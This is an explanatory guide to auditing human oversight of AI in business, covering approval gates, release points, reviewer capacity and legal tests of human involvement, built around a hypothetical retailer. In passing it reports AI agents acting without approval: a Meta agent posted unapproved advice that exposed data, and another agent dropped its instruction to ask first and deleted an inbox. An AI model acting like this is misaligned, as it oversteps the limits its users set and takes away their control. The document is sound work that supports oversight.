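# Auditing human oversight of AI in business processes: unreviewed outputs and the time it takes to notice a failure

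## What an audit of human oversight has to establish

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. This definition comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Companies use AI to answer customers, sort job applications and prepare payments, and many have a written rule that a person checks the output first. An audit of human oversight checks whether people follow that rule and what happens when they don't.

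The EDPS warns that adding a person to a decision process does not by itself improve outcomes, and that organisations should not use that person to deflect accountability for the system's decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, describes the worst case as an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to prevent it.

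For a business process that uses AI, the audit has to answer three questions:

1. Does the system only draft, or does it also act?
2. Do any of its outputs take effect before a person has examined them?
3. If the system began to fail overnight, how long would the failure run before someone noticed it and stopped it?

A hypothetical online retailer uses an AI system that writes 2,400 replies to customers a day, 100 an hour around the clock. Six reviewers work from 08:00 to 18:00. The firm's written policy requires a person to approve every reply.

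That policy proves very little about oversight, though the process owner, the person in the firm who answers for customer correspondence and its results, might well hand it to an auditor as proof. The system writes 1,400 replies between 18:00 and 08:00, when no reviewer is at work, and the policy doesn't show whether they wait in a queue until morning or go straight to customers. That depends on the software, which either has an approval gate (a technical block) that holds each reply until a named person approves it, or sends the reply unless somebody steps in.

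The approval policy doesn't show how many unreviewed outputs there were last month, meaning replies that reached a customer without a person having examined that version of the text. That number depends on what happened on particular days. The policy also doesn't show how long an overnight failure would go unnoticed. It may even discourage managers from asking, because a manager who believes that a person reads every reply has little reason to wonder how long a run of bad ones would last.

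*AS 2201* (2007), the American standard for auditing a company's controls over its financial reporting, usefully distinguishes deficiencies in design from deficiencies in operation. It comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States. A control is deficient in design when it is missing, or when it would not do its job even if everyone followed it. It is deficient in operation when the design is sound but people don't carry it out as designed, or when the person in charge of it lacks the authority or competence to do it well. The retailer's oversight is deficient in design if nothing holds back the night-time replies, and in operation if an approval gate holds them but reviewers clear the morning's backlog without reading it. A policy document is at best evidence about design, and the retailer's is thin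 evidence even of that, since nobody can tell from it what happens after 18:00.

### Preventive and detective controls

The same standard classifies controls by timing. Preventive controls are meant to stop an error from occurring, and detective controls are meant to find one that has already occurred. For an AI system, the natural dividing line is the release point, when an output takes effect outside the system. At the retailer, this is when the reply goes to the customer.

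The same person doing the same task can be a preventive or a detective control, depending on when she does it. A reviewer who reads a reply at 17:50 and then releases it is a preventive control. If she reads a reply at 08:30 that went out at 03:00, she is a detective control. If the reply was wrong, she can apologise to the customer and correct it, but the customer has had the wrong answer for five and a half hours. The firm may call both activities "review", which is one reason interviews about review can mislead.

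Unreviewed outputs are a measure of the preventive control because each one is a case in which it did not operate at all. Cases in which a reviewer looked but missed the error are separate, and are made more likely by automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong. The detective controls need a different measure, detection latency, which is the time from the start of a failure until a person recognises it. Containment time is the additional time until someone has stopped the effects. At 100 replies an hour, customers can receive another 100 faulty replies for every extra hour of either, if nothing holds them back.

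Official guidance leans towards prevention. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO)'s *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) puts new emphasis on prioritising preventive controls. The EDPS likewise considers oversight of a live system the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

That is a sensible priority, but auditing only the preventive side would be a mistake. The PCAOB notes that effective control often combines preventive and detective controls. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of AI oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or halts single outputs. In systemic oversight, someone studies the system's aggregate behaviour, often over days or weeks, and then retrains or redesigns it. Some failures are hard to see one output at a time. A reviewer at the retailer may find nothing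 odd in a reply that offers a goodwill voucher, and only someone who looks at the day's total would see that the system has offered one to everybody.

### Four kinds of evidence

An auditor can find out whether a control works by asking people, by watching them, by inspecting records, or by repeating the check. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from the least evidence to the most, and adds that asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. Applied to the retailer's claim that a person approves every reply, they look like this:

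| Kind of evidence, weakest first | What the auditor does | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Asks reviewers and their manager how approval works | People may describe the rule and not the practice |
| Watching | Sits beside a reviewer for an hour | Reviewers may take more care in company, and the hour is a daytime hour |
| Inspecting records | Compares the replies that went out with the approvals on file | An approval on file is proof of a click, not of reading |
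| Repeating the check | Takes replies that reviewers approved and checks each against the customer's order | The result covers only the replies in the sample |

An approval log is weaker evidence of human oversight than it looks. PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) addresses a similar problem in accounting, where a manager reviews a set of figures and signs them off. According to the alert, verifying the signature provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. Those managers were doing reviews such as monthly comparisons of results against budget. A reviewer who approves AI replies all day has far less time for each one, so a recorded click is hardly stronger evidence than a signature.

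An absence of complaints is also weak evidence that oversight works. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors must test a control directly and may not infer that it works because they found no errors in the accounts. A month without complaints at the retailer could mean that the reviewers caught every bad reply, but it could also mean that the system wrote few bad ones or that customers didn't bother to write back.

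The standard notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is. A single reply sent at 03:00 without approval is enough to disprove the retailer's policy that every reply is approved, while a hundred properly approved replies from a Tuesday afternoon do not establish it. The standard also allows a control to count as effective despite some deviations, so the auditor should separate the finding that the policy is false as written from the finding that the oversight is ineffective. The second finding depends on how many more unapproved replies there are and how much harm they could do.

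The PCAOB expects auditors to gather more evidence when a control is more likely to fail or when its failure would have worse consequences. Tests over a longer period provide more evidence than tests over a shorter one, and auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that staff cannot predict them. For the retailer, this implies at least that the sample should include nights.

The ranking holds only "ordinarily", and it fits some questions better than others. An auditor can use records to establish whether replies went out without approval, but records are much less useful for a failure that has not happened yet. In that case, the closest equivalent to repeating the check is a failure drill, in which the auditor times the response to a planned, harmless fault.

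### What Article 14 asks for

Europe's best-known legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the EU AI Act. It requires developers of "high-risk" systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider (the company that supplies the system) either builds these measures in or identifies them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place.

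The article then lists what the overseers must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate. They should understand the system's capacities and limitations, be able to monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They should be free to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not to use the system at all. They should also be able to interrupt the system, through a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

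Almost all of this concerns what people are *able* to do. Only for certain biometric systems that identify people does Article 14 forbid action on a result until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and even that rule has exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. For other high-risk systems, the text contains no demand that a person examine each output before release, and no limit on how long a failure may run. A company could therefore give its overseers every ability on the list and still send out a great many unreviewed outputs. (Whether a person's part in a decision counts as real involvement is a further legal question, with tests of its own.)

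The duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. For AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, which took the date from the text adopted in June. Answering shoppers' questions does not obviously belong to any of these areas, so Article 14 will probably never bind the retailer, though the retailer can still use its list.

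### Checklists or experiments

The short position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) sets out two approaches, at opposite ends of a range, to testing compliance with such a legal article.

One way to audit oversight is to turn the article into a checklist and check each item: the overseer knows about the tendency to overtrust AI, the overseer has had adequate training, there is a stop button. This is cheap and resembles other compliance testing. But an organisation can pass every item while its overseers catch nothing. Auditors could also keep adding items, such as the overseers' skills or the maximum length of a shift, and it is unclear how often they should repeat the check.

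The alternative is to test the oversight empirically. Overseers monitor the system for a set period while somebody measures whether they detect erroneous outputs, intervene when needed and override the decisions they should. A more ambitious version compares several designs, such as different ways of explaining the AI's output to the reviewer, to see which supports oversight best. Testing produces actual evidence of effectiveness, but Langer and colleagues think it requires people with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction, and often several studies before the conclusions are reliable. Findings from one setting may not carry over to another, and an update to the system or a change of staff may call for a new test.

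They suggest combining checklists and empirical tests, using a test when a checklist's results are not clear enough. They offer this as a starting point and list a workable combination among the open problems.

As it stands, the trigger looks wrong, because the dangerous checklist result is an unambiguous pass. The retailer could train its six reviewers, warn them about overtrust, install a stop button and collect three clear ticks, and none of this would affect the 1,400 replies written after hours. It seems better to treat the two answers differently. A "no" takes little effort to establish and is nearly conclusive, because if there is no way to stop the system, nobody needs an experiment to find the problem. A "yes" only means that the item is worth testing, and how thoroughly should depend on the stakes.

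The objection about settings also matters less for an internal auditor than for a regulator. A regulator writing standards for a whole industry needs results that transfer between firms, but the retailer's auditor needs to know about only one process, so a test tied to that process is enough. Her test is also easier to score because many errors in customer replies are factual, such as a wrong delivery date. By contrast, Langer and colleagues point out that requirements such as fairness have several competing definitions that cannot all hold at once, so a tester has no agreed right answer.

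Their warning that almost any arrangement can pass as compliant without concrete standards applies to every method. Without such standards, a firm can also defend whatever it did, in hindsight, as the best possible option. The auditor can guard against this by writing down what would count as a failure before looking at any evidence. For the retailer, one rule would be enough to start with: any reply that reached a customer without a person's approval counts against the policy, regardless of the time or the quality of the reply.

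## Telling drafting assistance from autonomous action

The retailer's process owner calls the AI system a drafting tool, and for most replies that may be true. A system is assisting with drafting when its output takes effect only after a person releases it, and acting autonomously when its output takes effect unless a person steps in. The same system can do both in the same minute, so a single label for the whole system is of little use. The auditor instead lists every release point and finds out what happens at each one if nobody does anything.

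### Listing the release points

The list should come from what the system can do, not from what staff say it does, because the retailer's reviewers have no way of knowing about replies that never enter their queue.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency from autonomy in AI agents, which are systems that can act through software tools such as a browser or an email account. Roughly, an agent has more agency if it has access to more tools, and more autonomy if its developers designed it to run with less user involvement. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day has less agency and more autonomy than one that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback. The inventory of release points is about agency. An auditor who begins with autonomy, by asking how closely people supervise the system, will hear only about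 the actions that people know it can take.

At the retailer, she would put these requests to the system administrator:

| Where to look | What to ask for | What it might turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Every account, key and password the system can use, and what each one permits | Access that somebody granted for a trial and never withdrew |
| Send and write permissions | Every mailbox, database and payment tool the system can send or write to | A right to change orders, in a system that staff describe as read-only |
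| Scheduled jobs | Every task that starts at a set time or after a set event | A batch that runs at 02:00 |
| Auto-approve settings | Every rule, exception or default that lets an output skip approval, with its date and author | A rule older than the approval policy |
| AI features in bought software | The vendor's list of such features and how the firm has set each one | A help-desk package that answers some customers by itself |

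A release point can also come in the middle of a task, where a review of the finished product will miss it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points this out for coding agents, which run commands and open files as they write software. A command can delete data and an opened file can expose a password, and neither necessarily leaves a trace in the finished code. A company that reviews every line of that code has checked only one of the agent's release points. The retailer would have the same problem if its system could change an order while looking it up to write a reply.

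People easily overlook a release point when the output is only text. Futurism, citing The Information and The Verge, reported that in early 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

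Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that no user data had been mishandled and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson added that a footer had identified the agent as a bot, and that the employee who followed the advice could have avoided the problem by checking it. A person made the technical change, but the agent's post was also a release, because it put an answer that nobody had approved in front of people who could act on it. The footer warned readers but did not stop the answer from being posted. An inventory would list the agent's ability to post to the forum under send permissions, whatever its users thought it was for.

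An inventory also goes out of date, sometimes without anyone at the firm changing anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August 2026, new sessions of its coding agent on several plans would start in "auto mode", in which an automated classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user to approve them. If a team had never chosen a setting, its approvals might have moved from people to software that day. Users who had set their own default kept it, and large business customers had to opt in at first, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

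Work in auto mode is autonomous action with an automated check, because an approval gate by definition requires a named person. This is true even if the classifier is a safer check than a tired user, as Anthropic argues. Auditors should date every entry in the inventory and review it again after each software update.

Some firms already keep a register of their agents. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, opened a call for evidence on agents in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO suggests that organisations register each agent to an owner and give it a set purpose, permissions and capabilities. It also expects them to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately, with approval thresholds that fit the risk. A register like this saves the auditor time, but she still has to compare it with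 the live permissions because it records only the intended ones.

### What happens if nobody acts

For each release point, the auditor asks what would happen to the output if no staff were present. The use is drafting assistance if the output would wait until someone returned, and autonomous action if it would go out anyway. This is a better question than "does a person check it?", which people tend to answer by describing a normal day, because the software's default behaviour is the same at all times.

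The auditor can check the settings to see whether the AI sends replies without review, but testing it is safer. At the retailer, she sends two messages from a test customer's account at 18:05, after the reviewers have left: a complaint about a damaged lamp and a question about where a parcel is. The reply about the parcel arrives at 18:06, with no reviewer there to approve it, while the reply to the complaint is still in the queue at 08:00 the next morning.

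The administrator finds the reason, a rule that sends order-status replies as soon as the system writes them. Somebody set it up before the approval policy existed, and nobody has looked at it since. So the retailer's ordinary replies are drafting assistance, and its order-status replies are autonomous action. Finding out how many replies are sent automatically requires a separate count. The AI system also decides which messages are order-status questions, so if it mislabels a complaint as one, the reply skips the approval gate.

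A trial like this has to cover each kind of output, because rules often apply to only some kinds. It also has to last longer than any timer in the software. If a trial could do harm, as with payments, the auditor can use a test copy of the system or search the records for an old output that nobody touched and check what happened to it.

Telling an AI system to ask before acting does not make it a drafting tool, because it can lose the instruction and act anyway. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes how this happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. She had told an agent built with OpenClaw, software for running agents on one's own computer, to ask for confirmation before acting. The agent worked as she wanted for weeks in a test inbox. In her real inbox, it lost the instruction and began deleting messages, and she had to run to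 the computer to stop it. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Futurism reports that the inbox was "nearly" wiped out.

Yue's instruction to ask first was only text that the agent was supposed to follow. The agent could delete mail the whole time, including during the weeks when it asked. An approval gate in the deletion software would have blocked each deletion until she approved it, whether or not the agent retained the instruction. The agent was therefore acting autonomously from the first day, and the weeks of asking made this harder to see. When a manager says that a system always asks, the auditor should find out what enforces this. If it is only a line in the system's instructions, the auditor should record the system in the inventory as autonomous action.

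### Bulk approvals, veto windows and handovers

Suppose a reviewer selects 300 waiting replies and approves them all with one click, without reading any. This is still drafting assistance, because the replies would have stayed in the queue without her approval, but they are also unreviewed outputs. The auditor should record both facts, which together point to a deficiency in operation rather than design.

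Coding agents often let the user approve an action once or approve all actions of that kind from then on. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, notes that two widely used tools, Copilot CLI and Codex, both distinguish one-off approvals from permission that lasts for a session or longer. Once a user has given lasting permission, the next such action goes ahead without anyone doing anything. The use becomes autonomous action when the user gives that permission, though the user may not think of it as a decision about oversight.

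A veto window holds an output for a set time and releases it unless somebody objects. This is autonomous action with a delay, though firms may describe it as approval. If the retailer held each reply for thirty minutes, a reviewer at 14:00 would have a real chance to stop a bad one, but at 03:00, with nobody watching, the customer would just get it half an hour later. The inventory should therefore give the length of the window and the hours when somebody is watching. If the timer instead cancels any output that nobody approves, the use counts as drafting.

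Sometimes an output goes to another system instead of a person. *What is ADM?* (2026), part of the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), gives an example. An insurer's system reads drivers' social media posts, rates each driver as safe or unsafe, turns the rating into a risk score and bases the premium on the score. Nobody sends the score to anyone, but it takes effect when the customer gets a quote. The auditor has to follow an output from system to system until either a person must act on it or it affects someone outside the business.

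An approval gate can be in the wrong place along such a chain. For example, if the retailer's system could write a refund code into a draft, and the payment software paid out as soon as it found a code in a saved draft, the customer would have the money before any reviewer opened the reply. The reviewer would be approving only the wording of the reply, not the refund.

It's also worth checking that the approver is human. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI", because agents increasingly work for other agents. A box marked "approval" in a process diagram could therefore mean that one AI system approves another's work.

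### Scores that decide which cases a person opens

A score is harder to classify, because it can take effect without the system sending or changing anything. If it determines which cases a person looks at, it has already affected those at the bottom of the list. Under the ICO's draft, a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by predicted urgency is making automated decisions if no person is meaningfully involved in the sorting.

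UK employers have often misjudged this distinction. The ICO spoke with over 30 employers about automated recruitment (A&O Shearman, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*). The conversations took place between March 2025 and January 2026 (Chambers, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*), and the ICO published its findings on 31 March 2026. The employers' tools typically analysed written applications or skills tests and scored each candidate's suitability.

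The ICO reports in its chapter *Meaningful human involvement* that most of the employers regarded these tools as decision support. Hiring managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates for the next stage by hand, so the employers thought that people were making the decisions. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that, in practice, the employers were using the tools to make decisions without meaningful human involvement. Managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and employers could not consistently show what they had done to prevent this.

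In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but in practice she concentrates on the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards these rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button.

This exposes a limit of asking what happens if nobody acts. In the case study, the red candidates' applications would presumably have waited if the manager had done nothing, so by this test the software only drafts. The test shows whether a person has to act before the process continues, but not whether that person reviews anything first. When a process includes a score, the auditor should also ask what happened to the cases nobody opened and whether anybody chose that outcome. The auditor should look at the bottom of the list, because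 a manager asked for examples of her work will naturally produce the candidates she read about.

The ICO's finding casts doubt on what firms report in surveys, although the ICO did not study a random sample and reported only that "many" employers were "likely" relying on solely automated decisions. *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO's draft assessment of the guidance's costs and benefits, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said that they check its outputs and 2% reported no oversight. It also cites a figure of 1% for UK businesses using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support" instead, and suggests that the true figure is low because many systems retain some human involvement. But its own recruitment study found employers who sincerely believed that people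 were involved in their decisions and were probably wrong, so the 1% figure is too low if other industries are similar.

### How often users approve without looking

Coding agents provide the best data on approval habits because they ask for permission often and the software records each answer. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. This suggests that the same people are willing to say no when a decision needs thought. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, but the company believes that many users click by reflex.

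The number of users who have removed the prompts matters more for the inventory. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without asking. Anthropic says 5% have a rule allowing any such command and another 43% have nearly equivalent rules. At some point, 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions begin with permissions bypassed. Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing the prompts with its classifier, so it had a reason to choose unflattering ones, but they come from recorded behaviour rather than recollection.

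The survey by Wu and colleagues covers 203 developers recruited in August and September 2026, mostly through LinkedIn posts, referrals and Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Of those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% also said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. An auditor who asked these developers whether they check the AI's work would get a truthful yes, but would learn nothing about the actions they approve this way. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than the others. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but a survey like this can't establish the cause. The sample is also not representative, and the researchers kept only about a third of 583 submissions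 after screening out duplicates, bots and suspiciously fast answers.

They also found that how much autonomy developers give their agents varies much more between developers than between activities. So "we use it for drafting" may be true of one employee but not of a colleague with the same job and software. Where individual users can change the settings, the auditor has to collect them for each user.

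Fatigue explains some repeated approvals. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study therefore cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust.

The prompts themselves are often poor, too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only cases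 where something went wrong, they cannot show how often automatic approval fails. They do suggest that an auditor should check whether a reviewer could tell from a firm's approval screen what approval would allow.

It would be unwise to apply the 97% figure to the retailer's six customer-service reviewers, because they are not programmers and can't switch off their own gate. But like the programmers, they approve a long series of mostly harmless items, and they are likely to feel similar pressure to find a shortcut.

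### Scales of automation

The yes-or-no test puts a reply that a human has thirty minutes to veto in the same class as one sent with no human involvement. Researchers have long used finer scales. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in 1978. They devised it for undersea teleoperation, the remote control of underwater machines, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Raja Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it into a model that applies levels of automation to four types of function, according to *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026).

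Separating the functions is useful because a system can be highly automated in one and hardly at all in another. The retailer's system looks up the order and composes the reply entirely by itself, but it cannot send ordinary replies. A single number for the whole system would not show that difference.

For AI agents, Feng and colleagues propose five levels, which they name after the role left to the user:

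1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. It may suggest an action but doesn't carry it out until the user approves.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and the agent share the planning and the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can request changes but may have no way to take direct control.
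4. **Approver.** The agent involves the user only when it needs a go-ahead in specified risky situations.
5. **Observer.** The agent acts with full autonomy and the user can only monitor it.

At the fourth level, staff are called "approvers", but the agent acts alone except in situations that somebody specified beforehand. The name could lead an auditor to think that people approve everything. Under the yes-or-no test, this level has two sets of release points, one with a gate and one without. The retailer's arrangement is similar, except that it requires approval for most replies and exempts one type.

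A scale is most useful after the yes-or-no test, for ranking the uses identified as autonomous action. *TrustX* recommends stricter governance at higher levels, and it would be odd to govern a reply with a well-staffed veto window as strictly as one that nobody could stop. A scale works less well as a first question. Wu and colleagues originally based a survey question on the five roles, but replaced it with a simple range from close supervision to independent work after people who tried it found the options difficult and slow to interpret. A manager can also argue for the most flattering of five options more easily than they can dispute whether the parcel reply arrived at 18:06.

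Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action. When the auditor reports that a use is autonomous, the process owner may object that the technology simply works that way. But usually somebody chose the level of autonomy and can change it.

### Legal tests of human involvement

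The law on automated decisions is narrower than the audit because it covers only decisions with serious consequences for a person, such as refusing credit or a job. But it is also more demanding, because a human's approval of those decisions is not enough if the human contributes nothing to them.

Under UK data protection law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Firms may make significant decisions this way, subject to some restrictions, but must provide safeguards. Under the draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should review the decision while this can still affect the outcome, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. She should also take the relevant data into account and have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs,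 limitations and risks.

The ICO wants human involvement in every decision about a person. It rejects occasional spot checks because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count. The involvement must also come before the release point, when the firm applies the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* uses "human intervention" for a review that a person can request afterwards, so a firm's appeals process is not proof of human involvement.

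The draft is more lenient than the audit on one point. When a system automatically applies a simple rule that a human set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the ICO doesn't regard this as a decision by the system. For the audit, software that rejects a card with nobody present is still acting autonomously, and somebody should know about it in case the rule is out of date.

The guidance still appears to be a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO indicated that a final version would follow in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. No final version seems to have appeared by early November. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027. The ICO has promised in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) to withdraw the previous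 guidance once it finalises the new one, so anyone relying on the draft can check its status by seeing whether the previous guidance has been withdrawn.

California's rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* responds to public comments on these requirements. Some commenters wanted it to be enough that reviewers are equipped to analyse outputs when appropriate, without having to review each one, and the agency disagreed. Others feared that firms would use a token human to escape the rules and asked for an explicit requirement of sufficient time and resources.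 The agency declined to add one, reasoning that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. A reviewer who has full authority but only three seconds per case would therefore probably fail the test.

The EDPS wants a "presumption of automation by default" where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, meaning that the organisation should treat the system as if it operated autonomously and apply effective oversight. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS says it is not offering a legal interpretation, and it does not claim that every system that makes recommendations is an automated decision-maker.

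| Test | When a use counts as automated | Force |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if nobody acts | The output takes effect anyway | Audit method only |
| ICO | No suitable person weighs the decision before the firm applies it | Draft guidance on a law in force |
| California | No reviewer understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision | Regulation |
| EDPS | Operators rely heavily on the recommendations | Advice, without legal interpretation |

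The EDPS's presumption appeals to auditors because it puts the burden of proof on the firm, but it has no threshold for "heavily". Reviewers who accept 97% of a system's proposals may be relying on it too much, or the system may be right 97% of the time, and an auditor would have to test the reviewers to find out which. The UK and Californian criteria are easier to check one by one, but a firm can meet the training and authority criteria only on paper.

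Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the binding EU rule, restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if they are based solely on automated processing. In August 2026, a European data protection authority fined a platform under this article for deactivating accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings with no human assessment. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* reports that 171 people had complained and that the decision was still open to appeal. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) identifies the company as Uber and the fine as 825 million euros. This was a clear case because no human was involved, but the National Law Review warns that routine approval of the system's recommendation is unlikely to be sufficient either.

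The retailer's order-status replies would probably pass all of these legal tests, because telling a customer where her parcel is isn't a significant decision about her. Its ordinary replies carry more legal risk, even though a reviewer must approve them. Some of them refuse a return, and the National Law Review lists refusals of returns among the uses that businesses should examine. Whether a refusal is significant enough depends on the case. If it is, and a reviewer approved it at 08:00 along with 299 other replies, the retailer would struggle to show that a person had made the decision.

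## Checking whether outputs are released without review

The trial with the lamp and the parcel showed that the retailer's system sends some replies without approval, but two test messages can't show how many. To find out, the auditor has to count unreviewed outputs in the firm's records. She starts by questioning the process owner, which takes very little time and helps her decide which tests to run.

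### Questions for the process owner

Hopkins, who has a background in investigations and operational risk, argues in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back* that "human review" covers at least three different safeguards: the reviewer can see what matters, she has a proper way to verify it, and her approval stays attached to whatever the organisation eventually uses. Hopkins would send back any risk assessment that lists only "human review".

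The auditor therefore asks about things she can later compare with records:

| Question | Answer that calls for a test |
|---|---|
| How many outputs took effect last month, and how many of them did a person approve first? | The same figure for both, taken from the approval log |
| Who approves, during which hours, and how long does a careful review take? | Shorter hours than the system's, or no idea how long a review takes |
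| What happens when the queue grows or a reviewer is ill? | "We catch up", with no extra staff |
| Which outputs need no approval? | "None", although the settings contain an exception |
| Can anyone change an output after approval? | "Only small corrections" |
| Who approved this one? (The auditor picks the output.) | A team name or an organisation chart |

According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams often point to an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight and assume that it is enough. Proper evidence would include a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, what triggers their intervention and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

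If the owner says that staff check 10% of outputs before release, then 90% are unreviewed by the firm's own account. The auditor does not need to test this and can go straight to asking whether it is acceptable.

The retailer's owner says the system sends 2,400 replies a day and a reviewer approves every one between 08:00 and 18:00, with no exemptions. The reviewers say a careful review takes about four minutes. At that rate, the work would take about 16 reviewers working all ten hours without a break, so something in this account is probably wrong.

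### Capacity

Six reviewers working ten hours each have 3,600 minutes a day, or 1.5 minutes for each of the 2,400 replies if they take no breaks and do no other work. At four minutes per reply, they could review 900 replies, or 37.5% of the total, so the other 1,500 got a quicker review or none.

The result depends on the four-minute figure, so the auditor should time a few reviewers while they check replies properly against customers' orders. The owner may still dispute her figure, so it helps to say that the firm's claim can be true only if a careful review takes 90 seconds or less, because the owner then has to defend a specific number.

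The length of the queue is a useful second check. If every reply really waited for a four-minute review, the backlog would grow by 1,500 a day and reach 15,000 after ten days. The retailer's queue is usually empty by 18:00. Either some replies bypass the reviewers, or the reviewers spend much less than four minutes on most of them. (Whether a quick review is good enough is a separate matter, which requires testing the reviewers.)

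A review team can run out of time as volume grows, even if the written procedure stays the same. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece by the programme executive Matthew Arthurs, describes a hypothetical insurer whose output rises from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 when it adopts AI. The review team stays the same size, so it checks perhaps 10% of outputs, and later 5%. The insurer can still produce a documented review process, but nearly all decisions pass without real scrutiny. The auditor should repeat the capacity calculation whenever volume rises.

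AI can also add to the work per item. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but adds fifteen minutes of checking by an experienced colleague. A firm that counts only the ten minutes saved may cut staff when it needs more reviewers.

### Working hours

For the next test, the auditor compares the mail server's log with the reviewers' rota and counts the replies that went out when no reviewer was on shift. On a typical night, 420 of the retailer's 1,400 replies go to customers unreviewed, and the other 980 are still waiting when the reviewers arrive.

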